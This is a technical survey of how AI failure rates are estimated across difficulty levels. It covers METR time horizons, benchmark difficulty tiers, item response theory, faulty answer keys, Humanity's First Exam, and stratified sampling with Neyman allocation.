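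The most recent figures come from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR needed longer tasks for the update because, as it had warned since May, its earlier suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

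The growth trend is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since people who give up would presumably have needed longer than those who finish. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

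The choice of tasks matters about as much. METR (2026) used only about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours, and its confidence intervals often ran from half the estimate to double it.

The shape of the curve is another source of error. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet had an estimated 50% horizon of 59 minutes. It had failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. The slope $m$ has an even larger effect on the 80% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours, the 80% horizon is 2 hours if $m$ is 1, but only 30 minutes if $m$ is 0.5. METR found that reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

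*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates the shape of the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI, using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes could reasonably form one tier, while tasks of 30 minutes to 5 hours should probably be split into more than one.

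Human time also leaves out much of what makes a task hard for AI. METR's main tasks have clear goals that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, for the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the results useful. A week-long horizon on programming tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can do a shorter task that depends on judgment.

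### How benchmark builders set tiers

Many benchmarks sort items by how many models answer them correctly. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) sorts 3,173 questions about the regions of France this way, using answers from 32 openly available models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

| Models correct | Initial tier | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | Easy | 808 |
| 40% to 80% | Medium | 1,393 |
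| 10% to 40% | Hard | 782 |
| Below 10% | Suspiciously hard | 190 |

Human reviewers researched the 190 suspicious questions. They confirmed 149 as hard and removed 41, usually because statistical sources disagreed or more than one answer was defensible. Six questions moved from Medium to Hard, and the final benchmark had 3,132 questions.

The cut-offs are simple, but they don't account for guessing. Each question has five options, one of which is "I don't know", so picking at random would be right 20% of the time. The Hard tier therefore includes both questions that some models can answer and questions on which all of them may be guessing. In the lowest group, the models scored below chance. They may have chosen "I don't know", picked the same wrong option, or given a good answer that the key counted as wrong.

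A small group of models also makes the tiers noisy. *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses 14 models to sort questions in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur into five tiers. A multiple-choice question is Medium if six to eight of the models get it right. If half of all comparable models would answer a question correctly, a random sample of 14 would place it in Medium only 58% of the time and in an easier or harder tier otherwise.

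A computer can generate puzzles of a chosen difficulty. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) built generators for 15 types of puzzle, such as sudoku and ciphers, in English, Korean or both. They adjusted settings such as the number of clues until one reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 75% of the Easy puzzles, 50% of the Medium ones and 25% of the Hard ones, give or take 10 percentage points.

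To check whether the settings fix the difficulty, they generated new puzzles for 24 combinations of task and tier. The reference model's accuracy stayed within the target band in 20 of them and missed by at most 7 points in the other four. With 100 puzzles, chance alone shifts the measured accuracy by about 5 points, so about four misses would be expected if the true accuracies were typically 5 points from the middle of their bands.

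Unlike a fixed list of questions, a puzzle generator has settings that define a distribution, so a tester can draw as many new puzzles as needed from a difficulty tier. If a model solves them all, the tester can use the number of puzzles to estimate an upper limit on its failure rate for that tier. That limit would apply only to generated puzzles, which few users ever send.

The tuning also showed that a puzzle's appearance is a poor predictor of its difficulty. In 7 of the 15 types, the Hard puzzles were no larger than the Easy ones. A tester who ranked these puzzles by grid size or number of variables would have put many of them in the wrong tier.

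### Faulty items

The 41 questions that CARTE's reviewers removed made up 22% of the suspicious group. Keeping them would have meant partly measuring how often models disagree with a bad answer key. This problem grows as models improve, because faulty items make up a larger share of the failures that remain. If 2% of a benchmark's items have a wrong key and a model gets 1% of the rest wrong, about two-thirds of its recorded failures will be due to errors in the key.

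Discrimination can help separate faulty items from hard ones. On a hard item with a correct answer key, strong models do better than weak ones. If the key is wrong, strong models give the right answer and are marked wrong, while weak models sometimes pick the keyed answer by luck. Success then doesn't rise with ability, and the fitted discrimination is close to zero. Hofmann and colleagues found that many of the items with low discrimination were mislabeled.

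This doesn't work when no model can solve the item, because strong and weak models then get the same result. People have to check those items, as CARTE's reviewers did. Checking only the hardest group also misses errors that the models share with the answer key. If the key is wrong and most models give the same wrong answer, the question will look easy.

### Whether people and language models can judge difficulty

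Human judgments predict model difficulty fairly well on average. Qu and colleagues studied MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and compared human-assigned levels from 1 to 5 with difficulties fitted to results from 140 models. The median fitted difficulty generally rose with the human level, with exceptions including level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra. Problems at higher levels, such as level 5, also varied more in fitted difficulty.

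Having a language model estimate difficulty from a question's text would avoid the expense of expert ratings and large trials, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) compared ten models' ratings of 1,031 ENEM questions with official difficulties based on students' answers. The best rank correlation was 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Giving every question the average difficulty produced a smaller typical error than any of the models' ratings. The models mostly underestimated how hard students found the questions, though the models were given written descriptions in place of any pictures.

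Better models may be worse at judging how hard a question is for students. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used reading and writing questions from a college admission test, labeled easy, medium or hard. GPT-4.1 recognized 43% of the hard questions, GPT-5.4 recognized fewer than 5%, and GPT-5 recognized none. Wang and colleagues suggest a "curse of knowledge", in which a model that finds a question easy can't tell that students will find it hard. Asking GPT-5 to answer as a weak student raised its agreement with the labels from 0.14 to 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

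These studies tested predictions of what students find hard, whereas the demand scales measure what a task requires. A rater can recognize that a question needs university chemistry without knowing how many people would fail it. Still, the results are a good reason to check a model's difficulty labels against real answers before using the labels to define tiers.

### Whose difficulty, and for how long

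A difficulty scale based on model results depends on which models produced those results. The ciphers in NOLLI are an example. The reference model solved 51% of the English ciphers and 55% of the Korean ones, which require splitting Korean syllables into their letters and putting them back together. The two sets were therefore about equally hard for that model, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 74% of the English ciphers and 6% of the Korean ones.

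The order of the tiers usually carries over to a new model, but the accuracy on a given tier, such as about 25% correct, doesn't. Across the models that could solve more than a few puzzles, accuracy fell from Easy to Hard in 85% of the 300 combinations of model and task. Choi and colleagues also recalibrated four tasks using two other reference models, and the tiers stayed in order in seven of eight cross-checks.

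Tiers defined by the share of models that solve an item also change as models improve. Under the IRT formula, models with ability 1 solve an item of difficulty 2 about 27% of the time, which would make it Hard under CARTE's cut-offs. Later models with ability 3 would solve it about 73% of the time, making it Medium. A report that a model passed "90% of Hard items" is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the date and the models used to define Hard.

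IRT offers a partial remedy. Analysts can keep the old item difficulties fixed and estimate only the new model's ability, so that progress appears as higher ability rather than as easier items. This works if the items' order of difficulty is roughly the same for the new model. It can fail if some questions have leaked into the training data, because those items become easy while others that were equally difficult don't. NOLLI freezes its generator settings within each version and would publish any recalibration as a new version, which at least keeps the meaning of each tier fixed.

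### One number and several skills

Using a single difficulty scale assumes that whatever makes one item harder than another does so for every model. This assumption fails for the Korean ciphers. The hardest items for a model that is good at ciphers but bad at Korean letters would differ from those for a model with the opposite strengths, so no single ordering could be right for both.

One model's failure rate can also vary widely between tasks in the same tier. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average failure rate in this tier is near one half, but it describes only a minority of the tasks. A tester who drew one task and repeated it six times could easily conclude that the model never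 fails in this tier, or that it always does.

Hofmann and colleagues tried IRT models with several abilities and got worse results. They wanted to rank AI models, and a single number may be enough for that if most models improve at everything together. A tester who needs to know where one model fails can divide each tier further by subject or by rated demand. In NOLLI, separating Hard ciphers into English and Korean would reveal DeepSeek-V4-Flash's weakness, but it would double the number of strata to test.

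## What results at one difficulty level say about another

It seems natural to assume that a model that does well on hard tests will also do well on easier ones, for example that a model that solves olympiad problems can do school arithmetic. Nobody makes the same assumption across subjects and languages, such as that a model that can answer legal questions in Spanish can also answer medical ones in Welsh. If results on hard tests did reliably carry over to easier ones, testers could run far fewer tests. Suppose a suite has five tiers and the failure rate in an easier tier is never higher than in a harder one. Then 299 tests without a failure in the hardest tier would bound the failure rate below 1% in all five, whereas testing each tier separately would take 1,495 tests.

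### When success carries down to easier items

The one-parameter version of item response theory (IRT) gives each model one ability and each item one difficulty, so results at one difficulty level can be used to predict results at another. A model that answers items of difficulty 2 correctly 90% of the time has an ability of about 4.2, so the formula predicts 98.5% success at difficulty 0. The prediction depends on all the items drawing on one underlying skill and on the tested model's success falling steadily as difficulty rises.

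Even the two-parameter version can violate the second condition. Suppose one item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.3, and another has difficulty 1 and discrimination 2. A model with ability 3 gets the easier item right 71% of the time and the harder one 98% of the time.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, measured how often such reversals happen on 25 benchmarks. They ranked items by how often a group of models solved them, then counted the pairs in which a particular model did worse on the easier item. This happened in about 6% of pairs for programming contests and logic puzzles, 26% for medical exam questions, and 29% for a set of puzzles about putting five objects in order. Some reversals are due to chance, because many pairs are almost equally difficult and the team often ran each item only a few times. Still, success on one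 hard item is weak evidence about a particular easier one, and averages over whole tiers are more dependable.

Even if success falls steadily with difficulty, a model's success rate on hard items only sets a minimum for its rate on easier ones. A model that solves 60% of hard problems would solve at least 60% of easy ones, but it could still fail as many as 40% of them.

### Older models that failed easy items

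In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The newest was a 2023 version of GPT-4. The tasks included adding numbers, unscrambling anagrams and naming the largest city near a given place. For each task they chose a measure of difficulty, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram, and converted it to a scale of how often people expect an average person to fail.

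Success fell with difficulty on every task, except for the BLOOM models on addition. But models made mistakes at almost every level, even the easiest, where no LLaMA model reached 60% success. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items, with no clear gain on easy ones.

So easy items really were easier for these models, as the inference requires, but a model that solved some hard items could still fail easy ones. The study left out models that reason step by step before answering. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, but these are anecdotes without failure rates, and those models are now outdated too.

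### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, some in text and some with pictures. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

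The questions in Humanity's First Exam form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

| What the score requires | Five best models |
|---|---|
| A right answer on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| At least one success in a family over several tries | 100% |
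| Consistent success across repeats and variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra did best on the strictest measure. Of the 12 models that Kelly and colleagues highlight, the lowest scored 18.6%.

A strict score is lower partly because it requires every answer in a family to be right. A model that gets each answer right 97% of the time, independently, will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The drop to 86% doesn't require any special instability, but it does show that the errors are spread out. The best models make at least one error in about one family in seven, so a tester can't remove the problem by excluding a few bad questions. Someone who asked each question only once would see 2% to 4% wrong answers.

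The 100% figure shows that the best models can do all of these kinds of task and sometimes fail anyway. A small change to the IRT formula describes this pattern:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1-\lambda}{1+e^{-(s-b)}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a *lapse rate*, the chance of an error on an item no matter how easy it is. If $\lambda$ is 3%, the success rate never exceeds 97%. This limit is hard to detect from results on hard items. On an item whose difficulty equals the model's ability, the success rate would be 48.5% instead of 50%, and a tester could just as well attribute the difference to slightly lower ability. A tester needs to run many easy items to find a small lapse rate.

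Kelly and colleagues contrast the errors with AI's recent achievements, including gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest and computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Success on such hard problems evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will always count coffee mugs correctly.

### What choosing questions by failure does

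The team used errors that people had posted on social media to work out which skills to test, then wrote new questions. In May and June 2026 they tried each question four times on each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if any model got it wrong even once. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, relatable and shocking for a leading model to fail.

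This filter can greatly raise the failure rate. Suppose the five models fail one time in five on 5% of the candidate questions and one time in a thousand on the other 95%. The average failure rate is then 1.1%. With 20 attempts per question, the filter keeps about 99% of the harder questions but only 2% of the others. The average failure rate on the questions it keeps is 14.5%.

Even with this selection, one real counterexample refutes the claim that models that solve hard problems never fail easy ones. But the 2% to 4% error rate isn't an estimate of how often these models fail on easy requests in general. It probably overstates that rate, and the published scores aren't enough to tell by how much. A question might have been included because the weakest of the five models got it wrong once, in which case a newer model might be no more likely to fail it than any other easy question.

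The same problem affects benchmarks at the other end of the scale. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) contains 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. Its builders rejected any question that a leading model answered correctly, and the University of Sydney (2026) attributes the exam's unusually low first scores to this filtering. We can therefore learn little from comparing the two exams about how success on ordinary hard questions relates to success on ordinary easy ones. More questions selected for model failure are coming, since Google is offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. A fairer test of whether results at one difficulty level predict results at another would draw easy requests at random from a usage log, before anyone knew how the models did on them.

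### More than one skill

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. This suggests that the questions don't meet the condition of testing a single underlying skill, because a model can be excellent at reasoning and still misread a picture.

*HumanSightBench* (2026), which tests many separate visual abilities, supports this. No model led on every ability, as one should have, apart from chance, if a single skill determined the results. For example, GPT-6 Astra did worse than Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colors. Counting accuracy stayed low, between 4.6% and 27.5%, even as overall accuracy rose.

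When a task needs several skills, its tier can also be misleading about which one is hard. *TuringSpace* (2026) uses interactive puzzles like the ones websites use to keep out bots. On the puzzles that require working out how an object would look after being rotated, folded or cut, 35 of the 63 failures came from misreading the picture, even though these puzzles look like tests of reasoning. Across the benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon failed 56 more attempts than GPT-6 Astra, and 39 of the extra failures were perception errors. The two models were about equally bad at predicting motion. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks and attributed 53% to perception and 5% to abstract reasoning.

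A tester can limit inferences between difficulty levels to a single skill. Success on hard counting questions is decent evidence of how a model will do on easy counting questions, but success on hard proofs is not.

Questions that are all easy for people may still vary in difficulty for models. *BrainBench* (2026) gave eight models 100 common-sense questions designed to be trivial for people, though it didn't check this with a formal human trial. Every model solved the same 10 questions in every run, and three others were never solved by any model. One category, about actions that defeat their own purpose, included questions from both groups.

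### A benchmark score as an average over difficulty

If results at one level can't stand in for results at another, it matters how many items a benchmark has at each level. Sun and colleagues put difficulty $z$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and write $s(z)$ for a model's success rate at that difficulty. The model's expected score on $n$ items is then

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(z_i)$$

This is the weighted sum over strata again, except that each item has its own place on the scale and a weight of $1/n$. Benchmark builders set these weights when they choose questions, usually without meaning to. An invented example shows that this choice can determine which of two models looks better.

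| | Easy items | Hard items | Score if 90% are easy | Score if half are easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 40% | 92.2% | 69% |
| Model B | 94% | 60% | 90.6% | 77% |

The team measures how far a benchmark is from the mix a tester wants using the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance items would have to move along the difficulty scale to turn one distribution into the other. If the target is an even spread, four items should sit at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If their difficulties are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, the average distance is about 0.24.

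The distance limits how misleading a comparison can be. Suppose model B's lead over model A changes by at most $L$ for each unit of difficulty. Moving an item by a distance $d$ then changes the lead on that item by at most $Ld$. If $W$ is the average distance moved, then

$$|\text{lead on the benchmark} - \text{lead on the target mix}| \le LW$$

If B's lead on the target mix is larger than $LW$, the benchmark is guaranteed to rank the two models correctly. With $L = 0.2$ and $W = 0.164$, the benchmark can misstate the lead by at most 3.3 points. The weakness of this bound is that we can't know $L$ without testing both models across the whole range of difficulty.

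Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks with one-parameter IRT, usually from the results of 12 models. They then calculated how far each benchmark's difficulties were from an even spread and the largest gap between neighboring items.

| Benchmark | Items | Distance from even spread | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
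| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| AMC23 (contest mathematics) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 |

Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a distance of at least 0.10 from an even spread of difficulty. ScienceQA is the largest benchmark and also the furthest from even, so adding questions of the same difficulty doesn't make the spread more even.

The team also removed items from eight mathematics benchmarks to make them more even, then checked whether each benchmark's ranking of the models agreed more closely with those of the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, but most of the gain came from Minerva-Math, whose correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790. Three of the eight didn't change.

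### Gaps in the scale

Eight of the 25 benchmarks had a gap of at least 0.10, meaning that at least a tenth of the difficulty range contained no items. This count is approximate, because the uncertainty in a gap was typically 0.02 to 0.04 and three of the eight gaps were below 0.13.

Sun and colleagues prove that the largest gap in difficulty between neighboring items determines what a benchmark can detect. Suppose training improves a model by at least some fixed amount across a band of difficulty. If the band is no wider than the largest gap, it could lie entirely inside that gap, and the improvement would not affect the results however many times the tester repeated the test. If the band is wider, it must contain at least one item, and enough repeats of that item will reveal the improvement. The same is true when a model gets worse across a band, which matters more to a safety tester.

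Their remedy, BenchFill, uses a language model to rewrite existing questions to fill the gaps, aiming for the difficulty in the middle of each gap. The program estimates each new question's difficulty by running the original group of models on it, then feeds the attempts closest to the target into the next round. People check the final choice. In one case, changing a chessboard puzzle from an 8×8 board with 6 black rooks to a 9×9 board with 7 raised its difficulty from 0.864 to 0.886, almost exactly the target.

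BenchFill added three such items to each of eight benchmarks, which reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 33% on average. A baseline that made the same number of rewrites, but from randomly chosen questions and without feedback, achieved 18%. The largest possible reduction with three perfectly placed items was 35%.

### What the method takes for granted

The 0.10 threshold applies to the mismatch between a benchmark and an even spread of difficulty. Sun and colleagues justify this default with a theorem about a tester who knows a model's average lead over the whole scale but not where on the scale the lead lies. Only even weighting always preserves that average, because any uneven weighting gives some region too little weight, and the lead could be concentrated there. They recommend a different target for testers who know what they need. Someone who wants the failure rate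 in use should weight each difficulty level by how often users send requests at that level, and users may send far more easy requests than hard ones.

Whether difficulties are evenly spread also depends on the scale. Suppose a benchmark's difficulties are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and someone replaces each with its square. The items stay in the same order, but half of them now lie below 0.25, and the distance from an even spread rises from zero to about 0.17, which would put the benchmark among the worst mismatches in the study. The logistic curve in IRT picks out one scale, but other curves would rank the items the same way and space them differently.

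The team then rescales each benchmark so that its easiest item is at 0 and its hardest at 1. A set of sums with one to three digits could therefore get a perfect result for coverage, because the scale ends at its hardest sum. Adding a much harder question can make the result worse. If 10 items have difficulties of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, each gap is a ninth of the range. Adding an item of difficulty 20 creates a gap of 11 out of 20, or 0.55. The measures can show whether a benchmark covers its own range evenly, but not whether that range is wide enough.

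The theorem about gaps is also in tension with how the team estimates difficulty. In one-parameter IRT, a model improves only by gaining ability, which raises its chance of success on every item. For a small gain, the improvement is largest on items whose difficulty equals the model's ability, and half as large on items 1.8 units easier or harder. If the easiest and hardest items are 7 units apart, the range between those two points covers half the scale, far more than the largest gap in any of the 25 benchmarks. If one-parameter IRT is right, an improvement can't fit inside a gap. Models A and B also can't swap places when the mix of difficulties changes, because the model with the higher ability is ahead at every difficulty.

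The theorems don't depend on one-parameter IRT, so this isn't a contradiction. The one-parameter curve could describe models in general well without accurately describing how a particular model changes in training. But the more a model's progress departs from the curve, the less useful an item's place on the scale is for predicting whether the model will improve on that item.

The team's own experiment illustrates this. They trained three models to improve near a gap, each on a different year's AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, and ran every problem 32 times before and after. No model gained significantly on the original problems, but adding a single BenchFill problem made the gain significant for all three. Working backwards from the reported averages, right answers on the added problem rose by 23, 27 and 32 out of 32. The last model therefore went from never solving that problem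 to always solving it, but gained only two right answers in 960 tries on the other 30. That looks more like learning one kind of problem than gaining ability across a band of difficulty. If so, a different problem of the same difficulty might have shown no gain.

Sun and colleagues compared their model with more complex ones. For 21 of the 25 benchmarks, the one-parameter version did better on a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters, and the two-parameter fits for the other four were unstable. Most fits with two or three abilities also failed to converge. These results are a good reason to use the simple model with these data, but much weaker evidence that AI models have only one relevant ability, because results from a dozen AI models can hardly distinguish several abilities.

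### Beyond the hardest tier

Extrapolating upwards is riskier than inferring downwards, because a model may do worse on harder items. Suppose a model passes all 299 items in the hardest tier, which supports a success rate of at least 99%. Under one-parameter IRT, its ability is then at least 4.6 units above the difficulty of that tier. This implies a success rate of at least 83% on items 3 units harder, but the lower limit falls to 20% on items 6 units harder. The actual rates could be much higher, since a perfect score sets only a lower limit on the model's ability. They could also be lower if the harder items need a skill that the tested ones didn't, such as keeping a plan consistent over several days. This is why METR had to add longer tasks instead of extending its curve past 16 hours.

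The curve may also level off. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) studied how the errors of models that handle both images and text fall as the models grow and receive more detailed images. The projected error fell almost to zero in 53% of the curves fitted to reasoning tasks and 72% of those fitted to perception tasks. But it leveled off at 20% or more in 33% of the reasoning curves and 20% of the perception curves. These floors are extrapolations to infinitely large models. If they are real, a forecast that assumes every error will eventually disappear would be badly wrong for those tasks.

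Wrong answer keys add to the uncertainty about results on the hardest questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 correctly would score about 84%, and a tester might conclude that it was near its limit when the lost points came from errors in the key.

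### What nearly solved benchmarks can still show

Researchers call a benchmark *saturated* when the best models score close to the maximum. They can no longer use it to rank those models, so they build harder benchmarks. But a tester who wants to show that failures are rare hopes for scores this high.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty questions from existing benchmarks, including six in mathematics that range from single operations to high school problems. It then looked for each model's *reliability frontier*, the hardest benchmark on which the model scores 100%. The revised benchmarks contain between 100 and 274 questions each. If the questions were drawn at random from a larger population, a perfect score would put the failure rate in that population below about 3% for the smallest benchmark and 1.1% for the largest. This is a modest claim, but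 it applies to a specific level of difficulty and doesn't rely on results from any other level.

The cleaning is essential because faulty items can account for most of the recorded failures of a model that scores 98%. Leaked questions are a problem too. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found signs that 13.8% of the questions in MMLU had leaked into training data. If a model scores 90% and got all the leaked questions right only because it had seen them, its score on the rest would be 88.4%. Leakage on this scale wouldn't account for a high score, but it would undermine a claim that failures are rarer than 1%, because correct answers to leaked questions would count as successes without being evidence that the model is reliable.

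Repeating a saturated test can also reveal failures that a single run misses. *Beyond accuracy* tested 12 models three times each on automating medical assessments. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed completely on at least one run. A tester who had run them only once might have ranked them among the best.

Finally, a solved benchmark can help check updates. If a model has answered 1,000 easy questions correctly and its next version gets 10 of them wrong, the developer has good evidence that something broke and knows which inputs to examine. Results on harder tiers might not reveal the problem, particularly if the new version improved on those tiers.

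## How many tests a stratified claim needs

Results in one difficulty tier are weak evidence about another, so a tester who wants to make claims about every tier has to run tests in every tier. Stratifying by semantic regime as well multiplies the work, since 20 regimes crossed with five difficulty tiers make 100 separate strata.

### Three claims about 100 cells

The zero-failure formula gives the cost of three claims a tester might want to make about these cells, each at 95% confidence.

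| Claim | Clean tests per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The overall failure rate is below 1% | About 3 on average | 299 |
| The rate in a cell is below 1%, taking each cell singly | 299 | 29,900 |
| The rate is below 1% in all the approved cells jointly | 757 | 75,700 |

If a complex agent run costs $5 to $15, as Bhardwaj estimates, testing the cheapest claim would cost at most about $4,500, while testing the most expensive would cost between $380,000 and $1.1 million. The cheapest claim requires a mix of tests that matches the true stratum weights.

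The last total is 253 times the first. A factor of 100 comes from the number of cells, since an average can be low while a small cell fails constantly, and only tests inside that cell can rule this out. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from making many claims at once. If every cell had a failure rate of exactly 1%, each would have a 5% chance of passing 299 tests, and the tester would wrongly approve about five of them. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% risk equally among the cells, which leaves 0.05% for each:

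$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05/100)}{\ln 0.99} \approx 756.3$$

The correction adds relatively few tests because the number each cell needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of cells. With 1,000 cells, each would need 986 tests instead of 757.

A tester who makes an all-or-nothing claim, approving the system only if all 29,900 tests pass, can skip the correction. A false approval would then require a bad cell to pass all 299 of its tests, which happens at most 5% of the time. But hardly any system would be approved, since even one that fails once in 1,000 tries in every cell, ten times better than the claim requires, would fail about 30 tests. In practice the tester will approve some cells and not others, and will then need the correction. With the corrected 757 tests per cell, the same system would get about 47 of its 100 cells approved.

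### Estimating the overall rate

Once some tests fail, the tester needs an estimate rather than a clean-run bound. If $\hat\theta_i$ is the share of failures among the $n_i$ tests in stratum $i$, the stratified estimator and its variance are

$$\hat\theta = \sum_i p_i\hat\theta_i, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \sum_i \frac{p_i^2\sigma_i^2}{n_i}$$

where $\sigma_i = \sqrt{\theta_i(1-\theta_i)}$ is again the standard deviation of a single result. The formula assumes independent tests drawn at random within each stratum.

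Under proportional allocation, $n_i = np_i$ and the variance becomes $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i\sigma_i^2$. The variance under simple random sampling is larger by $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(\theta_i-\theta)^2$, which comes from the differences between strata, so proportional allocation helps most when the strata have very different failure rates. Apart from rounding, its variance is never higher than that of simple random sampling, and it is never worse at finding failures.

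*Neyman allocation* makes $n_i$ proportional to $p_i\sigma_i$. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives both this rule and proportional allocation by minimizing $\sum_i a_i/n_i$ for a fixed total number of tests. The sum is smallest when $n_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{a_i}$. Setting $a_i = p_i^2\sigma_i^2$ minimizes the variance and gives Neyman allocation. A tester who knows nothing about the $\sigma_i$ can set $a_i = p_i^2$, which minimizes a cruder error bound that omits them and gives proportional allocation.

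Suppose a tester has 1,000 tests to divide among three strata.

| Stratum | Weight | Failure rate | $\sigma_i$ | Proportional | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70% | 1% | 0.10 | 700 | 411 |
| Demanding | 25% | 10% | 0.30 | 250 | 442 |
| Very hard | 5% | 50% | 0.50 | 50 | 147 |

The overall failure rate is 5.7%. With 1,000 tests, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.73 percentage points under simple random sampling, 0.65 under proportional allocation and 0.54 under Neyman allocation. A tester could match the precision of 1,000 randomly sampled tests with about 780 tests under proportional allocation or 535 under Neyman allocation.

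However, Neyman allocation requires the $\sigma_i$, which depend on the failure rates the tester is trying to measure. If the tester wrongly believes that the routine stratum fails only once in 10,000 tries, that stratum gets 65 tests instead of 411, and the standard error rises to 0.92 points, worse than with no strata. A small pilot doesn't reliably prevent this, because there is an 82% chance that 20 routine tests would all pass and suggest a $\sigma_i$ of zero. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Cai and Rafi that a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than a balanced split. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes updating the allocation after every test. Its algorithm randomly draws a variance for each stratum from the values that are still plausible, then puts the next test where the drawn variances predict the largest improvement. A stratum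 with few results therefore keeps some chance of getting more tests.

A tester who wants a bound in every cell needs the same number of tests in each, whatever the cells' weights. Neither allocation suits this goal, and Neyman allocation would take tests away from the cells that the tester believes are safe.

### How much stratified sampling has saved

Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, estimated the accuracy of image classifiers from small labeled samples. They predicted how likely the classifier was to be right on each picture and grouped the pictures into ten strata by that prediction. The reduction in labels needed ranged from none on one dataset to about fivefold on pictures of cars and tenfold on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Proportional allocation consistently matched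 or beat simple random sampling. Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than both because overconfident predictions led it to assign too few tests to a stratum where the classifier looked almost perfect. Fogliato and colleagues therefore recommend proportional allocation unless the predictions are well calibrated.

Gains on language models have been smaller. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a small model answer every question ten times. They sorted the questions into five strata by how much the meaning of the small model's answers varied, and used the consistency of those answers to estimate $\sigma_i$ for the larger model under test. Across four benchmarks, this method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels, with an average reduction of 22.9%.

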